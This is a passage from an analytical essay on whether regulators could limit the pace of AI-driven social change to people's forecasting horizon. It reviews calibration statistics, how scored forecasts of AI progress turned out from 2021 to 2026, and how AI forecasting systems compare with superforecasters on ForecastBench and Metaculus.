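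| 12 | 32 of 40 | 0.88 | Pass |
| 24 | 29 of 40 | 0.97 | Pass |
| 36 | 23 of 40 | 1.05 | Fail |

The horizon is 24 months. The city needs 36 months to retrain its workers, so if slowing down only spreads the same events over more time, the criterion limits change to two thirds of its current pace. But if two more of the 40 indicators had by chance landed outside their ranges at 24 months, the count would have been 27, the horizon would have dropped to 12 months, and the limit would have halved to one third.

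Such luck is common with 40 indicators. If the panel is perfectly calibrated and the indicators are independent, the share of outcomes inside the ranges will usually fall within

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 80% ± 12 percentage points.

This is why the first test has to accept anything from 28 to 36. A panel whose "80%" ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still pass more than half the time. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 250 independent indicators.

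Real indicators are not independent. Dillon expects long-range forecasts to go wrong together, because shared events affect many of them at once, and gives the pandemic's effect on forecasts from 2015 as an example. If the correlation between one miss and another is *ρ*, the margin for *n* indicators becomes

1.96 × √(0.16 × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

With a correlation of only 0.1, the margin for 40 indicators is 27 points. Adding more indicators barely helps, since the margin never falls below 25 points. The only remedy is to repeat the exercise over several separate periods, and four 24-month periods take eight years.

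### Wide ranges and convenient indicators

A panel that wanted a long horizon could give ranges so wide that they are always right, such as "between 0% and 100% of claims". The upper limit of 36 correct ranges is meant to prevent this, but a panel could still score exactly 80% without knowing anything by giving such ranges for 32 indicators and impossible ones for the other eight.

The second test has to prevent this by penalizing wide ranges. A standard score for an 80% range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. For the share of claims that software settles, a range of 20% to 40% scores 20 if the outcome is 30%, and 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 if the outcome is 45%. A range of 0% to 100% always scores 100, which would be worse than the score of almost any sensible trend. The score Buizza and Leutbecher chose for weather forecasts has a similar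 safeguard, because forecasters cannot expect to score better by reporting anything other than what they believe.

No scoring method can correct for a list of indicators chosen because they are easy to forecast. If AI companies helped to write the list, they could fill it with things that hardly change, and the panel would get a long horizon in the same way that PredictionBook users got good scores on distant questions. People with nothing to gain from a particular pace of change would have to choose the indicators before anyone made a forecast.

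The second test can also lead the rule to set a horizon of zero for change that people could have forecast. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked old forecasts of energy technology costs against the real costs in 2019. Models that extended past trends did better than experts, and almost all the forecasts underestimated progress. If trends also predict AI-driven change better than a panel does, the panel will fail the second test at every distance, even though people could have seen the change coming by extending the trend. A better rule would count the trend as one of the available forecasts and compare the best of them with a weaker baseline, such as "no change".

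### Waiting for the outcomes

The panel's 24-month forecasts come due in January 2029 and its 36-month forecasts a year later. By then AI may be changing society at a different speed, and the measured horizon will apply to a period that has ended. If the regulator has slowed the change, the horizon should have become longer, but nobody will know by how much until more forecasts come due.

The organisers of a large forecasting tournament on existential risks are also waiting to learn whether people who forecast well over short periods do so over five to eight years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they will find out as questions about 2030 resolve. Dillon adds that people who draw the wrong lesson from a set of ten-year forecasts may need another ten years to discover their mistake.

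For trends there is a way around the delay. An analyst can take the data up to 1990, extend the trend to 2000 and compare the result with what happened, then repeat this for every other starting year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies and found a formula that describes how forecast errors grow with distance. In the simplest model of this kind, costs follow a steady trend with random yearly shocks of typical size *K*. If the analyst estimates the trend from *m* years of data, the typical error after *t* years is

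*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The error three years ahead is about 1.9*K* with 15 years of data and about 2.4*K* with three. Many indicators of AI-driven change have short histories, so their trends will be less reliable than those of older technologies, but an analyst can estimate how much less without waiting until 2030.

This method does not work for a panel, because people cannot forget what happened after 1990. Researchers can test people's past foresight only where someone recorded the forecasts at the time, as in Tetlock's 25-year study of forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons.

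Successfully acting on a forecast also makes the horizon harder to measure. If the panel predicts that half the city's claims handlers will lose their jobs and the city prevents it, the forecast counts as a miss. The better society uses its foresight, the shorter the measured horizon becomes. The panel could instead forecast what will happen if nobody intervenes, but no one can score that forecast if the city does intervene.

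### Signs that arrive sooner

Defenders of the criterion can reply that other safety rules also rely on rough measures. Companies use capability thresholds largely because they cannot calculate the risk itself, and Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is not an exact measurement of anything. This is a good reply to anyone who demands precision, but it is weaker against errors as large as niplav's, where fitting two reasonable curves to the same Metaculus data gave results of 75 days and 3.6 years. By contrast, a model either passes or fails a hacking test, and the company knows the result within days.

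Their stronger reply is that some evidence about the horizon arrives early. The simplest evidence is the rate of surprise. If the panel is calibrated, about eight of its 40 ranges should have missed after six months. If 16 have missed, the regulator has a warning by July 2027. A calibrated panel would have that many misses well under 1% of the time if the indicators were independent, but roughly one time in ten if the misses had a correlation of 0.1, so the regulator should look for a shared cause before acting.

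A regulator can measure how much experts disagree as soon as they answer a survey. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. A regulator who measured only disagreement would therefore miss the uncertainty that each expert reported, as well as any errors the experts share.

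How much experts revise their forecasts is also evidence of how far ahead they can see. The same panel first answered a question about AI's overall impact on society in the summer of 2025, and the organisers have since repeated the question (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If experts change their forecasts for 2030 substantially every year, their current ones deserve little trust. Stable forecasts are weaker evidence, because the experts may not have noticed that they are wrong.

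All three signs are better at revealing a short horizon than at confirming a long one. Breitung and Knüppel note that the errors of rational forecasts grow as they look further ahead, so forecasts that already fail at six months should not become accurate at 36 months. Exceptions occur when events are rare, as with the non-experts' nuclear forecasts in Tetlock's study. Such exceptions should be less common for indicators that change every quarter.

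A regulator could therefore measure a forecasting horizon for a fixed list of indicators over six or twelve months, with a wide margin of error. It could not measure a single horizon for society as a whole, because the result would depend on the choice of questions, forecasters and baseline. It also could not confirm a long horizon in time to decide whether to allow faster change. In the city of insurers, the panel's forecasts could show by mid-2027 that change was too fast, but they could not show that it was slow enough until 2030.

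## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody has yet scored a panel of forecasters on a fixed list of AI-driven changes. The closest evidence is a small set of scored forecasts from 2021 to 2026, most of them about what AI models would be able to do. AI usually progressed faster than these capability forecasts predicted, even when the forecasters were specialists. Forecasts of AI's effects on revenue, work or politics are much rarer, and some predicted too much change while others predicted too little.

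### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to write explanations that would improve others' forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

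| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025. Information theorists measure how surprising an event is in bits:

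surprise = −log₂(probability)

The olympiad result was about as surprising to the superforecasters as a fair coin landing heads five or six times in a row. If one head counts as one bit of surprise, the result was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. The two groups' Brier scores differ little, at 0.95 and 0.84.

One surprise of this size is weak evidence of poor forecasting. If a calibrated person gives many events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 will happen. But all four results surprised both groups in the same direction. These misses probably share a cause, since better language models raise all four scores, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

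The experts' forecasts about AI may have been more accurate only because the experts were more optimistic about technology. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

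Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The tournament therefore shows no period, even one of less than three years, over which people forecast better than the trend rule. The questions favored the simple rules, because many were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. The rules would not have helped with the olympiad, where no AI had won a medal by 2022 and there was no trend to extend.

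People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so a government cannot use the scores to decide whose estimate of the danger from AI to trust. One question, which resolves in 2030, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

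### METR's task time horizon

Test scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. METR's task time horizon has no such ceiling, and many AI forecasters now extrapolate it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated how long a task takes people when a model completes it half the time.

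The usual calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs. A model with a time horizon *h* then completes a task that takes a person time *t* with probability

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. Some forecasts use the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of *h*, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks.

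In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025. METR revised its task set in January 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* put the new growth rate at about tenfold a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

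| Period or estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In its November update, METR still found exponential progress in some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

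Equal steps on this scale differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Crossing that easy stretch may explain some of the speed-up in 2024, but the best models were past it by March 2025, and growth has accelerated since.

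The newest models are also hard to measure, because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress.

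### A survey that was mostly right

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
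|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
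| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. The respondents could evidently predict benchmark scores a year ahead, but they were not typical. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected this later predicted the scores just as well.

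The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

### Grading a scenario

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its authors have checked its many dated numbers against events. They express the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that progress is half as fast as in the scenario.

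*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Grouping the predictions into categories gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The main shortfall was in software benchmarks. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

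The forecasters' preliminary figure had risen to 75% by July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. Part of the August increase may come from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the list. Even at 75% of the scenario's pace, an event placed 12 months ahead would arrive after 16 months, which is a small error for such an unusual forecast.

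The same forecasters then badly underestimated progress. They concluded from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was five months ahead of the scenario, and that less than three months earlier their most aggressive model had given it a probability of under 4%. That is a surprise of more than 4.6 bits, nearly as large as the superforecasters' surprise at the olympiad.

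The evidence is unusually hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the usual rate of progress. A forecast that looks wrong compared with the central estimate might look reasonable compared with the low end of that range.

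### Milestones that came early

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

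His own record shows how quickly a good forecast can go out of date. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In both cases, he had expected faster progress than most people did.

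The largest forecasting error was about the hardest problems in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, and their median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast. Todd had given a 7% chance to such a result by the end of 2027.

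Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates this pattern of underestimation. A record score in September can prove a December forecast too low, but no one can show that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too optimistic, but he could not yet count it as a miss in his review.

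The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, had a similar experience within a few weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

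The panel has changed its broader views much less. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 8 stands for inventions such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1 and the superforecasters' from 7.5 to 7.9. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. These revisions are small enough to suggest stable opinions, but they went in the same direction as the misses on benchmarks.

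### Forecasts of effects

The criterion depends on forecasting AI's effects on society, and very few such forecasts have been scored. The survey, the scenario, the panel and Todd's review yield about a dozen, most of which are in the table.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue rate, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
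| Largest AI company's revenue rate, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue rate, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem, end of 2025 (survey) | 2% | 0.6% |
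| OpenAI raises its risk level for hacking in 2025 (survey) | 60% | Yes |
| The same for biological and similar weapons (survey) | 30% | Yes |
| The same for autonomous action (survey) | 65% | Yes |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Expected | Did not happen |

Four of these eleven forecasts cover the revenue of largely the same companies, so together they are little more than one independent test. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many survey respondents had extrapolated two- or threefold growth. The three safety forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. They concern how OpenAI would classify its own models, which is only an indirect measure of danger.

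None of the eleven is about job losses. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd considers them right so far. This supports "no change" as a baseline, but it does not show that anyone could foresee when employment will start to change.

Prominent public predictions of how quickly AI would change work have tended to be too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had come due by September 2026. Four had failed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The list is a poor sample because it comes from an unsigned website that picks the most prominent claims, but it shows that people can underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks while overestimating the disruption it causes.

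The longest record comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical forecasts were mostly right and its political and cultural ones mostly wrong. The technical forecasts included chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents. The political and cultural ones included a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. The technical forecasts were impressive over five years, though people remember this scenario partly because it did well.

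Capability forecasts cannot easily fill the gap, because benchmark gains carry over unevenly to real work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on benchmarks and real work grew at the same rate, a factor of 33 would be about 18 months of progress, but Naam finds that the horizons on real work are falling further behind.

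Forecasts of AI catastrophes can't be scored yet. The panel's latest survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about events such as AI killing more than 10% of the world's population. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, that will be only weak evidence that these estimates were more accurate than much higher ones.

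### Did people ignore the trend?

Forecasters may have missed because AI is already advancing faster than people can foresee, in which case the criterion would require slower change. Or the progress may have been predictable, and people ignored the evidence. In that case, governments could easily forecast further ahead by extending trends before asking anyone for an intuitive judgment.

Some people did ignore trends. Epoch AI reviewed people's reasons for underestimating scores on Cybench and found that many had not extrapolated from past scores. They had reasoned instead that the test was hard or that companies would avoid publishing alarming results. On FrontierMath, the median respondent in the AI Digest survey had expected 40% by the end of 2025, so Todd could have avoided so low a forecast when he later predicted 32% by the end of 2026. Todd says he set many of his forecasts halfway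 between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

But people who did follow a trend were often wrong too, because the trend changed. If the 80% time horizon had doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would have reached about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The panel's experts and superforecasters predicted almost exactly this, though they may not have calculated it that way. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have reached about 7.6 hours.

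The same error is larger over a longer period. Someone who extended the seven-month doubling time from 50 minutes in March 2025 would have expected a horizon of about 2.5 hours in February 2026 and 12 hours in June 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, 16 months early. Even the bottom of its 95% range, 5.3 hours, would have been about eight months early, though METR had revised its tasks in the meantime. Suppose that software needs a 12-hour horizon to replace the claims handlers in the imaginary city of insurers. Under the forecast, a three-year retraining programme that began in March 2025 would have seemed likely to finish nine months after the software arrived. In fact, the programme would have had just over two years left to run when the software arrived.

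A forecaster who allows for acceleration still has to guess by how much progress will speed up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

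The record therefore suggests that people who follow AI closely can forecast benchmark scores about a year ahead. That horizon is shorter when the rate of progress changes, as the panel found in May and the AI Futures Project found in November, and extrapolating a trend does not help predict first-time achievements such as the olympiad gold. The city needs forecasts three years ahead, so even a reliable one-year horizon would be much too short. A dozen forecasts are too few to establish any horizon for AI's effects on jobs and institutions.

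Well-informed forecasters now disagree more than ever about future AI progress. Lifland and colleagues all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they put the chance that it can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are revising their forecasts too quickly, because METR's evidence is about automating AI research and does not show that skill in other fields will follow. In a survey six months earlier, which used a somewhat different definition of AGI, the expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The earliest of these forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027, but the city would have to decide now which to believe.

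## Whether AI forecasters extend the human horizon

The forecasting-horizon criterion limits change to what people can forecast, but it doesn't forbid them to use machines. By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. A city council that consults such a system may be able to forecast further ahead than its own economists can, and the criterion would then allow faster change. That depends on whether AI forecasts are also accurate years ahead, which no test has shown, and on whether a forecast still counts as human foresight when the people who act on it cannot check it.

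### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks, the institute releases questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates with public data. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Forecasters give one probability for each, and they can see a recent market price.

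In July 2024, superforecasters answered a set of 200 questions. They were clearly more accurate than the best language models of the time, which did about as well as the median of a survey of ordinary people.

Later systems do more than put the question to a model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, explain how the company Cassi builds a forecast:

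1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final probability.
5. If the question comes from a market and the forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

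The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. In the same round, xAI did equally well with a simpler method, giving its model search tools and averaging eight forecasts.

### Level with the superforecasters

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Cassi's *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The *p*-values for the other two companies were about 0.15, so their systems could easily be a little worse than superforecasters without the test detecting it.

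On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10.

On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by 0.017 and Cassi by 0.022. The margins of error overlap almost completely.

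Dominus also found that 442 of the 527 entries tested scored significantly worse than the market price they were shown, so they would have done better by copying it. The institute ran its own plain models with and without the price. On market questions, they scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools, so the best systems probably depend on the price much less. Still, the imaginary city of insurers has no prediction market on its claims handlers' jobs, so a forecasting system there would have no price to start from.

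The comparison with people is also out of date, because the superforecasters answered in 2024 and no AI system of 2026 has answered the same questions. The organisers adjust scores for question difficulty so that the two groups can be compared. On market questions, they subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published results by early December.

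Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound because teams did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

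Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are of little use to anyone making a decision. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI forecasting system, cites ForecastBench questions about chess players' ratings and questions about podcast rankings in a Metaculus series as examples.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same months. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the table, a score of zero would mean the best bots and the professionals were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

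| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the gap statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots had almost caught up with the professionals by spring 2026. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions both groups answered that season, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four of them did by summer.

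A team of the ten best bots forecast better than a team of all 274, scoring −0.26 in the summer against −12.08.

Metaculus's test includes numeric and multiple-choice questions as well as yes-or-no ones, and its professionals forecast as a team, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint. But a hundred questions are too few to detect a small difference. ForecastBench tests AI systems on thousands of questions, though its human forecasts are old. The two tests have different faults but both show almost no gap, so the best AI systems probably match top human forecasters over short periods.

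Their skill is uneven, however. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that giving models news articles improved their forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because the models gave rumours too much weight. A system that forecasts layoffs in the city could make the same mistake whenever a newspaper speculates about a merger.

### Weeks, not years

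ForecastBench includes questions about the next ten years, but its results so far come mostly from questions with much shorter horizons. A new system gets a preliminary score about ten days after it enters, when only its seven-day forecasts have come due. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, so by the institute's announcement in mid-July, only the entry's seven-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have been scored.

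The spring 2026 Metaculus questions resolved within about five months. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), an earlier comparison of language models and experts, used questions that resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that models combined new information more slowly than prediction markets as events approached, which is slight evidence that models do relatively better when the outcome is further away. But its questions were short-range too.

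No existing test shows that AI has extended how far ahead good forecasts can reach. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts from 2024 come due in July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. The first three-year comparison will therefore be with models from 2024, which were already clearly worse than the superforecasters at short range. Cassi's three-year forecasts from May 2026 come due in 2029.

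How much of an AI system's advantage in 30-day forecasts carries over to three-year forecasts depends on the reason for the advantage. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Such research mostly improves a forecaster's knowledge of the present.

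Under the ecologists' formula, halving the error in a forecaster's estimate of current conditions extends the horizon only by the time errors take to double. If errors about the city's labor market double every six months, extending the horizon from one year to three takes four halvings, so the system's estimate would have to be 16 times as accurate as that of the city's economists.

AI could extend the horizon further by understanding causes better than people do, but whether it can is disputed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and that people are already near that limit. Alexander expects a clear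 answer within two years, but an answer that soon would cover only short-range questions.

Language models may add nothing to forecasts of trends. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no established evidence that language models extrapolate series of numbers more accurately than specialised statistical models. In one experiment, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy the same or improved it.

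Developers could test long-range forecasting skill without waiting until 2029 by training a model only on text written before 2016 and asking it about 2026. They would have to make sure no later text got in, because, as Karger and colleagues warn, models' stated knowledge cutoffs can be wrong. The test would also measure a model trained on less data than the ones people use today.

### When AI forecasts AI

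In the July post, Alexander asked two AI systems whether a project to prevent respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated the probability at 7%, Preseen's at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's answer took five minutes and cost $8.

The agreement is limited evidence of accuracy because companies usually build these systems on the same few frontier models, so two systems can share a mistake. FutureSearch's system also generated the explanation that halving colds would be extraordinarily difficult "without transformative AI acceleration". A forecast for 2040 that leaves out much faster AI progress is of little use for deciding how quickly to let AI advance.

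AI forecasters, like human superforecasters, have underestimated AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. A single miss could be bad luck, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters generally underestimate AI.

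The instructions people give these systems may contribute. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favor the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, but the criterion is meant for periods when the world changes quickly.

A regulator would also have to consider who supplies the forecasts. Two of the companies that matched superforecasters in July, xAI and Google DeepMind, also develop frontier AI. A longer horizon would let them move faster, so they would have a reason to overstate how far ahead their systems can forecast, or to train those systems on the questions used to set the speed limit. Even if the companies were honest, a city's council, insurers and union could all miss the same error if they consulted the same model, whereas three separate groups of economists would have argued about it.

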